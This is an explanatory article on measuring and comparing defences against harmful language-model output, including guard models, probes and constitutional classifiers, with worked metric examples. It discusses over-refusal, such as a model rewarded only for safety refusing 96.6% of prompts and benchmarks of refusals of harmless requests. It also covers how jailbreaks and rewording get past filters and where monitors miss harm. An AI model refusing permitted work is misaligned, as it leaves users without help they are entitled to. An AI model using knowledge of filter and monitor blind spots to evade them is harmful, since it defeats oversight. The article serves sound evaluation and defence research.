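# Comparing defences against harmful outputs of language models using shared baselines

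## What is measured when two defences are compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce harmful text, such as working advice on a weapon or a script for a fraud. A defence is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to prevent such output. Companies and university groups keep publishing new defences, and they usually report that the new one stops more attacks than an older one, blocks less harmless use, or scores higher on a benchmark (a fixed, shared set of test items with a scoring rule).

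Each of those claims is based on a count. A tester collects harmful and harmless items, runs the defence on them, and counts what it stopped and what it let through. The arithmetic is simple, but the decisions made before it need more explanation and can change the result greatly.

### What counts as harmful

Whether an output counts as harmful depends on a policy, a list of what the model should not output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic built around its Claude models, and calls their policy a constitution. It lists restricted and permitted content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it prohibits content on purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

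Another developer would define harmful output differently. Many defences rely on a guard model, a separate classifier that reads prompts, answers or both, and flags policy violations. According to *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which documents one such model, the guard's categories are "not a claim about what constitutes harm in general", and what counts as unsafe in politics or religion is a product decision. Labelling takes judgement even when there is a policy to follow. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial filter for messages on platforms with young users. He labelled a victim's account of a scam as harmful if the scam was ongoing and harmless if it was over, because only an ongoing scam requires a moderator to step in.

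The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team that has a third label, "controversial", for content on which sensible policies differ. The guard treats such content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Strict mode agrees better with the labels in Aegis, a public benchmark, while loose mode agrees better with those in a test set from OpenAI. Two guards scored on different benchmarks may therefore have been measured against different definitions of harm.

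### Where a defence can act

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences into five types by the point at which they act. First, the developer can train the model further on selected examples until it refuses harmful requests by itself. This training must be repeated for each new model, but the finished model needs little extra computation to run. An input filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model and blocks it if it looks harmful. A change to the prompt usually adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's message. Internal monitoring takes place while the model is producing its answer, and an output filter checks that answer before the user sees it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists six stages because it separates filters that block an answer from methods that revise it.

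Monitoring inside the model often relies on a probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while producing each word. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that a probe reuses work the model has already done, whereas a text filter would run a second language model over the output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

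Deployed systems combine several of these defences. Anthropic's 2026 system runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the underlying model has its own safety training. This complicates comparison because testers can't measure every type of defence in the same way. They can run a filter over a list of texts and count the ones it flags, but to test safety training they have to send the model requests and read its responses.

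### From four counts to a percentage

Filters are the simpler case. Suppose a guard model goes through 1,000 harmful items and 10,000 harmless ones, and flags 850 of the harmful items and 50 of the harmless. Every item lands in one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 850 true positives (TP) | 150 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless | 50 false positives (FP) | 9,950 true negatives (TN) |

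The usual measures are ratios of these cells. Detection rate also goes by the names recall and true positive rate.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 850 / 1,000 = 85% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 50 / 10,000 = 0.5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 850 / 900 = 94.4% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) | 89.5% |

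Even filling in the cells requires some conventions. Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only if the filter recommended acting on it, such as by blocking it or sending it to a moderator; a message that the filter merely recorded counted as passed. *Case as Judge* (2026) lets a moderation system abstain and counts an abstention on a harmful item as a miss.

Detection rate and FPR are each calculated from one row of the table, so they hold steady if the tester adds more harmless items of the same kind. Precision combines both rows, so it depends on the share of items that are harmful. It is 94.4% on this test, where one item in eleven is harmful. If the same guard screened a million messages of which 1,000 were harmful, it would catch 850 of those and wrongly flag about 5,000 others, giving a precision under 15%. Tuzhykov found the same effect with real figures. The filter's precision was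 between 95.7% and 100% on English test sets that were about half harmful, but a deliberately pessimistic estimate for traffic that is 1% harmful was roughly 8% to 20%.

F1 has the same problem because it averages precision and detection rate, weighting the lower of the two more heavily. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their company's own detector in *Gate AI* and calculated that flagging every item in their test collection would give an F1 of 84.44%, which implies that about 73% of the items were attacks. On the 11,000 items above, flagging everything would give an F1 of 16.7%.

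Two guards with the same F1 can also make quite different errors. A guard that caught 950 of the harmful items in the example and wrongly flagged 173 harmless ones would again score 89.5%, with a third as many misses and more than three times as many false alarms. Which guard is better depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do to the operator. *ExpGuard* (2026) therefore reports the FPR and the miss rate alongside F1, as well as the detection rate at FPRs of 1% and 5%.

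For a whole system, guard and model together, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). The tester starts from a set of harmful goals, things an attacker might want from the model, and sends an attack for each: a prompt meant to get past the defences, also called a jailbreak. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each answer is harmful. Then:

ASR = goals for which the judge finds a harmful answer / all goals tried

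How many attempts each goal gets, and how often the judge errs, both change the result.

ASR usually does not equal 100% minus the detection rate. As Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, an attack on a guarded model succeeds only if the guard lets it pass and the model's own safety training also fails. Suppose the 1,000 harmful items in the example are attacks, one per goal. The guard misses 150. If the model refuses 90 of those on its own, the ASR is 6%; if it refuses none, the ASR is 15% with the same guard.

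A model can also achieve a low ASR by refusing everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment in which a small model was trained with the guard's verdict as its only reward. The share of answers that a separate judge rated safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, while the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Another version, which was also rewarded for helpfulness and penalised for refusing, reached 86.5% on safety with a 5.3% refusal rate, so the first version would rank higher if only safety were compared. The refusal rates also need careful interpretation, because 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful and many of the refusals were therefore appropriate. The first version's scores on separate mathematics, coding and science tests hardly changed.

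### Four kinds of baseline

A baseline is whatever the new defence is compared with. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish two claims that are easily confused. The claim that one attack success rate (ASR) is higher than another describes what happened in particular tests. The claim that one method is superior is a judgement that goes beyond those tests, and it requires the two rates to measure the same thing. They compare this to a drug trial, where nobody would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate beat the old treatment's three-year rate. How far a developer can go from the first claim towards the second depends a good deal on the baseline.

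The easiest baseline is an undefended model, and beating it supports the claim that the defence has an effect. Sharma and colleagues found that a model with their filters refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% without the filters. The model without filters was not completely undefended, since it still had its ordinary safety training. Models also differ a lot in how often they give harmful answers before a defence is added. When Luo and Han sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests, up to five times each, Vicuna (an older open model) gave a harmful answer to 58 of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so for five. A defence can therefore show a much larger improvement on Vicuna.

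Comparing an elaborate defence with a simple one, such as a keyword list or a small classifier, tests whether it performs well enough to justify the added complexity. If both defences are trained, they have to be trained on the same data. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) does this when it compares small classifiers that run on ordinary processors with guard models that need graphics chips. It puts results for off-the-shelf guard models in an appendix because those models were trained on other data, which could account for a difference in performance.

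Rerunning a rival defence on the same items and with the same judge supports the claim most readers care about, that the new defence beats the old one under these conditions. Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack both a new classifier and their own implementation of Anthropic's previous design. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 to the newer, about half the rate. The conditions still differed in some ways, such as which Claude model each system guarded, though the researchers did not expect that difference to matter much. Whoever reruns a rival defence is also often a competitor, with less practice at running it well.

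The easiest option is to copy the rival's published figure. On its own, this shows only that two numbers from two tests differ. A rerun can give a very different figure. *DynaGuard* (2025) includes a rerun of NemoGuard, an Nvidia guard model with a published F1 of 77.5 on the WildGuard benchmark. The rerun gave 64.5, apparently because some of the guard's outputs lacked a field needed for scoring, although the other published scores came out as expected. A new guard with an F1 of 70 would score above or below NemoGuard, depending on which figure its developers used.

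Cunningham and colleagues give both a published baseline and a rebuilt one for their final system's refusal rate. The system refused 0.05% of real user traffic. In the text, they compare this with the 0.38% published by Sharma and colleagues, an improvement of more than seven times. Their results table gives a rate of 0.073% for their rebuilt version of the previous design, which makes the improvement about one and a half times, and I would trust this smaller figure more.

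Copying comparison scores from other reports seems to be common, at least among developers of language models in general. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) used language models to classify 40 technical reports on openly released models. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports, and in 8 the developers had rerun the rival models under one setup.

### What an abstract leaves out

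Here is an invented abstract of a familiar kind:

> We present Lockgate, a guard model that reduces attack success rate to 3%, compared with 11% for the previous best guard. Its average F1 on public safety benchmarks is 92, with false positives below 1%.

Nothing in it need be false. At least seven choices are missing, though:

- Goals: the 3% could refer to a hundred requests about fraud and insults, or to a handful about biological weapons.
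- Attacks: they may be old ones that any recent guard saw in training, or new ones from people who knew about Lockgate and adjusted to it.
- Harmless items: staying below 1% on everyday chat is much easier than staying below 1% on questions from chemists and nurses.
- Threshold: a guard typically gives each item a score, and somebody picks the score above which it flags. The ASR may come from a strict setting and the false positives from a lenient one.
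- Judge: a strict judge and a lenient one would give different ASRs for the same answers.
- Sample size: 3% and 11% could be one goal and four goals out of 36.
- Baseline: the 11% may come from a rerun or from somebody else's paper.

An average F1 score can also mislead. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its largest guard an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best rival. According to a note under the table, the average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, scored better on each benchmark. Averaging the printed scores for one mode at a time gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both slightly behind PolyGuard. There is an argument for switching modes, since the benchmarks follow different policies and an operator could pick the mode that suits. But an operator has to pick without knowing the correct labels, and the rivals in the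 table had no second mode.

If Lockgate's developers had rerun the earlier guard and given the counts, the lead might well have shrunk, and the abstract could have read:

> We tested Lockgate on 100 goals from a public benchmark, with five attacks fixed in advance. It let 3 goals through, while the previous best guard, which we ran ourselves, let 6 through. We set both guards to flag 1% of 5,000 everyday chat messages, and the same language model judged all the answers.

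## Coverage: which harms and attacks a reported figure speaks for

The second Lockgate abstract gives the number of goals and attacks but not the kinds of harm. Developers often fill this gap by stating how much their defence covers, which can refer to several quite different numbers.

### Five meanings of coverage

Suppose Lockgate's website advertises "coverage of 40 categories of harm". Its developers might have five figures in their files:

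| What "coverage" refers to | Lockgate's figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Categories named in the policy | 40 | The developers wrote the policy |
| Categories tested | 12 | Their benchmark has items for only 12 of the 40 |
| Attack types tested | 5 | They picked five published attacks |
| Share of harmful items caught (detection rate) | 90% | They counted flags on the benchmark's harmful items |
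| Share of another detector's flags reproduced | 95% | They ran a larger guard on chat logs and counted how many of its flags Lockgate repeated |

All five can be correct even if Lockgate catches nothing in the 28 untested categories. The 90% might come mostly from insults, a sixth attack might get past the guard every time, and the 95% does not measure harm that the larger guard also missed.

In the strict sense, a defence covers only the harms, attacks, languages and settings on which somebody has shown it to work. Listing 40 categories in a policy does not meet that standard, because anyone can add a category without showing that the defence works on it.

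### From a written policy to test items

HaloGuard 1.0 is an openly released guard model from Astroware AI. Its technical report, *HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026), describes a policy of 46 documents, which the developers call constitutions. Twenty-nine describe harmful content, and 17 describe harmless content that the guard should let through. The documents contain 2,940 subcategories, or about 64 per document.

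The pipeline uses the subcategories to generate data. For every harmful subcategory, it writes harmful prompts and pairs them with harmless ones that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the purpose, for example from committing a fraud to reporting on one. It then varies the style, adds attack patterns and produces versions in 46 languages. The developers split the resulting 1,259,451 prompts, roughly 430 per subcategory, into training, evaluation and test sets.

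They point out that earlier open guards had about 9 to 14 categories, and argue that writing harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones required finer categories. This is a reasonable argument about training, because a generator given only the word "cyber" may write a thousand variations on the same phishing email. Giving it a hundred narrower topics forces it to write more varied examples.

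The count of 2,940 subcategories is weak evidence of how well HaloGuard detects harm, though. Its headline results come from seven public benchmarks, on which the smaller of its two models misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of harmless ones on average. Those benchmarks have their own categories and labels, so the averages do not give a detection rate for any one of the 2,940 subcategories. The count also depends on how finely the developers divide each harm. Splitting "fraud" into fifty named scams would add 49 categories without covering any new harm. And since HaloGuard checks only users' prompts, none of its categories covers harmful text that a model produces in reply to an innocent-looking prompt.

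A developer could check whether a guard covers the harms on such a list by testing each subcategory separately on prompts kept out of training. A harder test would leave a whole subcategory out of training, to find out whether the guard detects kinds of harm it wasn't trained on.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, used a similar pipeline to build a benchmark. It has four steps:

1. A software agent finds official policy documents in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracts their text. It collected more than 150 documents.
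2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helps to pull out individual rules and group them, which gave over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories.
3. Language models with little safety training write items that break a given rule, and a further prompt produces harmless counterparts on the same topic.
4. The pipeline recasts items as statements, questions, instructions and conversations, and adds attacks to some of them.

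This produced more than 100,000 items, on the order of 100 per rule. The number of categories is more informative here than it is for a policy, because each category has test items and Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards on the benchmark. Coverage still depends on the source documents, so a harm that no regulator, company or professional body had written about would be missing.

Harm without bad intent is also easy to leave out of a benchmark. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes it in the definition of a safety test and gives the example of a user who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. Nobody is breaking a rule, but a wrong answer could injure someone. A test set containing only rule violations would not measure how a defence handles such cases.

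### When the test items are not harmful

Each step from policy to item can also introduce mistakes. A model may misread a rule, or write an item that sounds sinister but breaks no rule. In measurement research, content validity is how well a set of items represents what the test is supposed to cover, and face validity is whether the items look right to a sensible reader.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked both for a published set of 160 prompts, which another research group had written to test jailbreaks. The set has ten prompts in each of 16 categories, and every prompt was supposed to break the usage policies of large AI providers. Chouldechova's group became suspicious because models complied with so many of the prompts without any attack. Llama 2, one of the more cautious open models, complied with 31% of them, and Vicuna with 52%. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate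 for certain models was between 80% and 94%.

Reading the prompts showed that those models seemed very unsafe because most of the prompts were harmless. Several adult-content prompts asked for ordinary information, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. In the category on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one prompt would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven prompts were borderline, and that two were clearly fine.

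The group that wrote the prompts reported an ASR above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Only one of the ten goals is a clear violation, so it can account for at most 10 percentage points of that ASR. The rest, more than 70 points, came from borderline or allowed goals.

Items like these also give the wrong defence a higher score. On these ten prompts, a guard that flags only the clear violation would get a detection rate of 10%, while one that flags anything mentioning politics would get 100%. The second guard's false positives would show up only if the tester also ran it on harmless political questions.

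HaloGuard's developers found similar problems when they reviewed their guard's remaining failures. They concluded that most of the harmful prompts it seemed to miss were harmless prompts with the wrong label. The audit of the 160 prompts makes this easy to believe. But reviewing only failures can only improve a guard's score. Some of the prompts it flagged correctly according to their labels may also be mislabelled, and correcting those labels would turn successes into false positives. A fair correction would review a random sample of all the items, preferably without showing reviewers the guard's decisions.

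### What an average hides

Even when every label is right, a single detection rate mixes easy and hard categories. In this invented example, two guards go through the same 1,000 harmful items:

| Category | Items | Guard A flags | Guard B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 400 | 388 (97%) | 340 (85%) |
| Fraud | 300 | 285 (95%) | 255 (85%) |
| Self-harm | 150 | 138 (92%) | 129 (86%) |
| Malware | 100 | 84 (84%) | 85 (85%) |
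| Biological weapons | 50 | 5 (10%) | 41 (82%) |
| **Pooled detection rate** | 1,000 | **90.0%** | **85.0%** |
| **Average of the five categories** | | **75.6%** | **84.6%** |
| **Worst category** | | **10%** | **82%** |

Pooling divides total flags by total items, and guard A leads by five points on that measure. Guard B leads by nine points on the category average, which gives each of the five rates equal weight. An abstract that gave only the 90% would be accurate, but an operator worried about biological weapons who relied on it would buy the wrong guard.

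A pooled rate weights each category by its number of items. That makes sense if the mix of items matches the harmful traffic the operator expects and a miss does about the same damage in every category. Often neither condition holds. Test builders can collect thousands of insults, but they need experts to write prompts about biological weapons. A category average weights every category equally, which is also arbitrary because it depends on how someone divided up the harms. If the developers of guard A split harassment into five subcategories, each with a rate of 97%, their category average would rise from 75.6% to about 85% even though the guard flagged no additional items.

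Reporting the worst category keeps a 10% result from being hidden, but it becomes less reliable as the categories get smaller and more numerous. If a guard caught exactly 90% of harm in each of 2,940 subcategories and a tester tried ten items in each, about 38 subcategories would score 60% or lower by chance, wrongly suggesting that the guard had weak spots. It is therefore most useful to publish the whole table with its counts, so that readers can apply their own weights and see that guard A's 10% is 5 out of 50.

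Gaps as large as guard A's do occur. Kang and colleagues give detection rates for 12 areas of their benchmark. The averages below give each area equal weight:

| Guard | Average | Best area | Worst area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 3B (IBM) | 82.0% | Cybersecurity, 90.0% | Code, 54.6% |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 75.5% | GDPR, 90.2% | Code, 50.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 53.5% | Law, 86.6% | Education, 31.4% |
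| Llama Guard 3, 1B (Meta) | 47.5% | Cybersecurity, 53.3% | Education, 43.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 40.5% | Cybersecurity, 75.9% | GDPR, 3.4% |

Llama Guard 4 caught three quarters of the harmful cybersecurity items but only 3.4% of the items that violated GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Meta may not have intended the guard to enforce that law, in which case the low figure shows a limit of scope more than a fault. Either way, an operator who has to comply with GDPR needs to know that the guard misses almost all of these violations.

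A newer version of a guard can improve on some items and get worse on others, so which version looks better depends on what a developer tests. On messaging items, the detection rate rose from 36.3% for Llama Guard 2 to 49.4% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and 54.8% for Llama Guard 4. On GDPR items, it fell from 60.2% to 24.5% and then 3.4% across the same three models.

The small Llama Guard 3 has the most even profile of the five, which is a bad sign here. On messaging items, its F1 of 46.7 and detection rate of 44.1% imply a precision of just under 50%. Kang and colleagues designed the set to be balanced between harmful and harmless items, so the guard did about as well as chance, flagging harmless messages about as often as harmful ones. A table of detection rates by category should also include the FPR for each category.

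### Harms and attacks on one grid

Attack types raise the same problem as harm categories, and the two can interact. A guard may recognise a direct request about malware but miss it inside a jailbreak, or the reverse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduces BELLS, a benchmark that sorts prompts separately by how harmful they are and by whether the user asks directly or through a jailbreak.

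The post that accompanies *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a dataset of 990 direct prompts, split equally between harmful, borderline and benign, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions from three families of attack. The prompts fall into 11 harm categories, from harassment to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the harmful direct prompts are spread evenly, each category has 30 of them.

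In tests in January and February 2025, two of the specialised products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, flagged 0% of the direct prompts in some highly dangerous categories, including weapons of mass destruction and malware. LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but flagged 0% of prompts disguised by simple changes to how the text was written. No system detected more than 80% in every category.

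The results on benign prompts suggest why. Some of the products flagged every question inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, so their output apparently depended mostly on the template and little on the request itself. General-purpose language models did better overall when the researchers simply asked them to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), so testing them on plain dangerous questions is arguably unfair. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a misuse filter in real use has to handle all of these. The 0% is a serious warning to an operator who planned to use one of these products as the only filter, but it is poor evidence that the products fail at their own job. A developer who used them as baselines for a new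 content filter would be beating tools built for a different task. The study also covers only five specialised products, as they stood in early 2025, and it tested one of them, Llama Guard, on direct prompts only.

BELLS also combines its results into one score, and the weights show how much of a grid can disappear in the process:

| | Asked directly | Inside a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Detection rate, 25% of the score | Detection rate, 25% of the score |
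| Borderline | Not scored | Not scored |
| Benign | FPR, 50% of the score | Not scored |

The researchers left out borderline prompts and benign jailbreaks because their correct labels are open to dispute. As a result, the hot chocolate mistake does not lower the score. If the score uses 100% minus the FPR, a guard that flagged every jailbreak template and ignored every direct question would get 0 points for direct harm, 25 for jailbreaks and 50 for harmless prompts, or 75 out of 100. A guard that never flagged anything would get 50. The researchers also discuss the separate cells, which are much more informative than the total.

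Three families of attack are also only a sample of those that exist, and a guard's 0% on one of them gives little idea of how it would do on a fourth. Other groups, including the research organisation FAR.AI with its set of attack components, have tried to establish a wider common list.

BELLS also tested language models as their own safeguards. It asked each model whether a prompt was harmful, and separately sent the prompt to see whether the model would answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdict and behaviour disagreed on about 30% of prompts, and those of Mistral Large and Grok-2 disagreed on more than 50%. Sometimes a model answered a question it had classified as harmful. A tester therefore can't infer a model's refusal rate in a category from its detection rate, and has to measure both.

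### When another detector supplies the labels

The benchmarks discussed so far use labels that their builders assigned. Real traffic has no labels, so companies that want to know how a detector performs on it often use a stronger detector's outputs as labels. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report a figure measured this way for a system at Anthropic. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment includes whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. Like a probe, the system reuses the model's own computation, so it adds little of its own.

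At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That classifier was another language model with a detailed prompt, so the 78% is a rate of agreement with that model. The figure is easily misreported. In 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, Claude simply catches 78% of potential violations.

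The two would be equal only if Claude did as well on the harmful conversations that the reference classifier missed as on those it caught. To see how much this matters, suppose that traffic contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and that all the reference classifier's flags are correct:

| Reference classifier catches | Claude repeats 78% of these | Claude's true detection rate if it catches none of the rest | If it catches all of the rest |
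|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 741 | 74.1% | 79.1% |
| 800 | 624 | 62.4% | 82.4% |
| 400 | 312 | 31.2% | 91.2% |

If the reference classifier catches a share r of all harm, and Claude catches a share m of the rest, Claude's true detection rate is 0.78r + m(1 − r). The published 0.78 does not determine r or m. Harm that both detectors miss is left out of the calculation because no one has labelled it as harm. The classifier's misses can also distort the FPR. If the tester treats everything the classifier passed as harmless, each miss that Claude correctly flags counts as a false positive.

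There is some reason to expect a low m. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned self-assessment from examples produced by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and tends to miss what that model misses. If the reference classifier resembles Mythos Preview, Claude and the classifier will often miss the same conversations.

Other evidence suggests that m is above zero, at least relative to Anthropic's other tools. Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case that 凤凰网 describes, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Such finds show that the system adds something, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them because nobody knows how many similar cases remain hidden.

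In a harder test, Anthropic also removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then measured detection in the missing category. 凤凰网 reports that detection hardly fell, and that for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. This is better evidence of broad coverage than any count of categories, although the model had certainly read about fraud before this training began.

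To estimate what both detectors miss, a company needs labels from another source. It can have testers plant harmful conversations in the traffic, follow up reports from victims and the police, or pay people to read a random sample of what neither detector flagged. Reading a random sample is the least biased of these methods, but it is slow. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged conversations will probably find no harmful ones.

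Coverage also depends on how a company uses a detector. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. A live block lets attackers see which message triggered it, so they can reword their request until it gets through. Anthropic therefore runs the system in the background and groups its flags by customer every night, so attackers don't learn when Claude has flagged them.

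## False positive rates: which harmless traffic, and what counts as a block

A defence's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the harmless items it is tested on, just as its detection rate depends on the harmful ones. A guard that flags 1% of everyday chat may flag a quarter of the questions in a chemistry exam.

### The same filters on four sets of text

The false positive rate can vary widely, as tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show. Sharma and colleagues trained one version to block information about chemical weapons and ran it on four sets of mostly harmless text. Two came from language model exams, MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. A third came from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT.

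| Text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | Increase in refusals | 0.38 percentage points |
| MMLU chemistry questions | FPR | 1.50% |
| 1,000 WildChat items about chemistry | Blocks on top of the model's own refusals | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | FPR | 26.05% |

The highest figure is nearly 70 times the lowest. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lack the chemistry knowledge to tell advanced but harmless questions from dangerous ones. As evidence, they found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the exam questions while resisting attacks equally well.

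The FPR can be low for ordinary traffic and high for GPQA because the overall rate is an average weighted by each user group's share of the traffic. If 1% of conversations resembled GPQA questions and the filters blocked 26% of those, they would add only 0.26 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate can therefore be very low even if a small group of specialists finds the product nearly unusable.

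Few chemists send exam questions to a chatbot, so the WildChat result is probably a better guide to their experience. Claude itself refused 3.6% of those requests, and the filters raised the unanswered share to about 7%. Some of the blocks may have been correct, because the prompt used to select the conversations screened only for chemistry, not for harmlessness. A university would have to test the filters on its own staff's questions to learn its own rate.

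The paper also gives production figures for two other versions. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, had an FPR of about 1.74%. Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so quoting that effort alongside the 0.38% combines two different systems.

### An increase cited as a refusal rate

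Sharma and colleagues report that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points when they added the filters to a model that already refused some requests. Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the 2026 successor, cite this increase as "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic" and compare it with their own 0.05%. They measured the 0.05% from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a system scores live traffic without acting on it.

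An invented example shows how these measures differ. Suppose Claude on its own would refuse 150 of 5,000 harmless conversations, and the filters flag 25 of the same 5,000, including 6 that Claude would have refused.

| Measure | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate of the filters | 25 | 0.50% |
| Increase in refusals | 25 − 6 = 19 | 0.38 points |
| Refusal rate of the whole system | 150 + 19 = 169 | 3.38% |

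A developer deciding whether to add the filters needs to know the increase in refusals, 0.38 percentage points, but users experience the total refusal rate of 3.38%. Someone who read "a refusal rate of 0.38%" would expect about a ninth as many refusals as users actually get.

The successor's 0.05% is a flag rate, while the older system's 0.38% measures added refusals. Filters cannot add more refusals than the number of flags they raise, so the older system's flag rate must have been at least 0.38%. If the mismatch has any effect, it makes the successor's improvement look smaller than it was.

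Other differences could make the improvement look larger. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues describe their figure as a share of queries. If a query is one message and a conversation has five, a filter that flags 0.076% of messages at random will flag about 0.38% of conversations. The two systems also enforced different policies and guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.073% for a rebuilt version of the older design avoids most of these problems.

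Their results also show that equal refusal rates on one harmless dataset may not stay equal on another. They set the rebuilt design and a newer one, which reads each answer together with its prompt, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the rebuilt design refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%, about half as much.

The 2026 system relies partly on a probe inside the model. When all the classifiers were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate text classifiers did. The 2026 system's 0.05% rate is therefore weak evidence that it blocks chemists less often than the first system did.

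Another weakness of using production traffic as a harmless set is that nobody has labelled it. Treating every flag as a false alarm makes little difference when the flag rate is several percent, but it matters at 0.05%. At that rate, if one query in 10,000 asked for help with a weapon and the system caught them all, a fifth of its flags would be correct.

### Prompts that only look harmful

Ordinary traffic contains few borderline requests, so a tester may need tens of thousands of conversations to find a handful of false positives. Researchers therefore collect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

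*XSTest* (2023) has 250 such prompts, including some that use violent words figuratively. One version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Adding a safety prompt, a simple defence, raised the number that a Mistral model fully refused from 2 to 24.

A model can get a perfect score on harmless prompts by answering everything. *OR-Bench* (2024) therefore pairs its borderline prompts with a set of toxic ones that a model should refuse. Its results can be used to partly check developers' claims, which outsiders could not reproduce when companies had replaced XSTest with private test sets. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3 refused fewer harmless requests, whereas *OR-Bench* found that it refused more than other models. Both can be true if Anthropic was comparing Claude 3 with its own earlier models.

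Some harmless prompts resemble prompt injections because they contain words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a set of these prompts, called NotInject, and scored detectors on it separately from ordinary harmless text. Four open detectors wrongly flagged more than 40% of the NotInject prompts, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

These sets test more than one weakness. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran guard models on PHTest, which has harmless questions such as how to kill a mosquito. Their own guard flagged about 12% of PHTest but nothing in NotInject. On PHTest, false positive rates ranged from 2% for the largest version of Google's ShieldGemma to 72% for a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian. At the same threshold, however, that ShieldGemma model missed a lot of harm, with an average F1 of 35.7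 on six other benchmarks, compared with 84.9 for the researchers' own guard.

The ranking of two detectors can even depend on where the harmless prompts came from. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on two sets of harmless prompts. They selected 872 prompts about security and related topics from public collections and wrote another 600 to resemble attacks.

| Detector | FPR on prompts from public collections | FPR on prompts written for the test |
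|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| DeBERTa, trained by Shire and Kim | 31.4% | 48.1% |

ProtectAI's detector does much better than Llama Guard on the first set and much worse on the second. Shire and Kim advise against ranking these detectors because their thresholds were set in different ways. But each detector's threshold was the same on both sets, so the reversal must come from the prompts. DeBERTa, a small language model that Shire and Kim trained as a detector, flagged only 1.24% of the harmless items in its ordinary test set.

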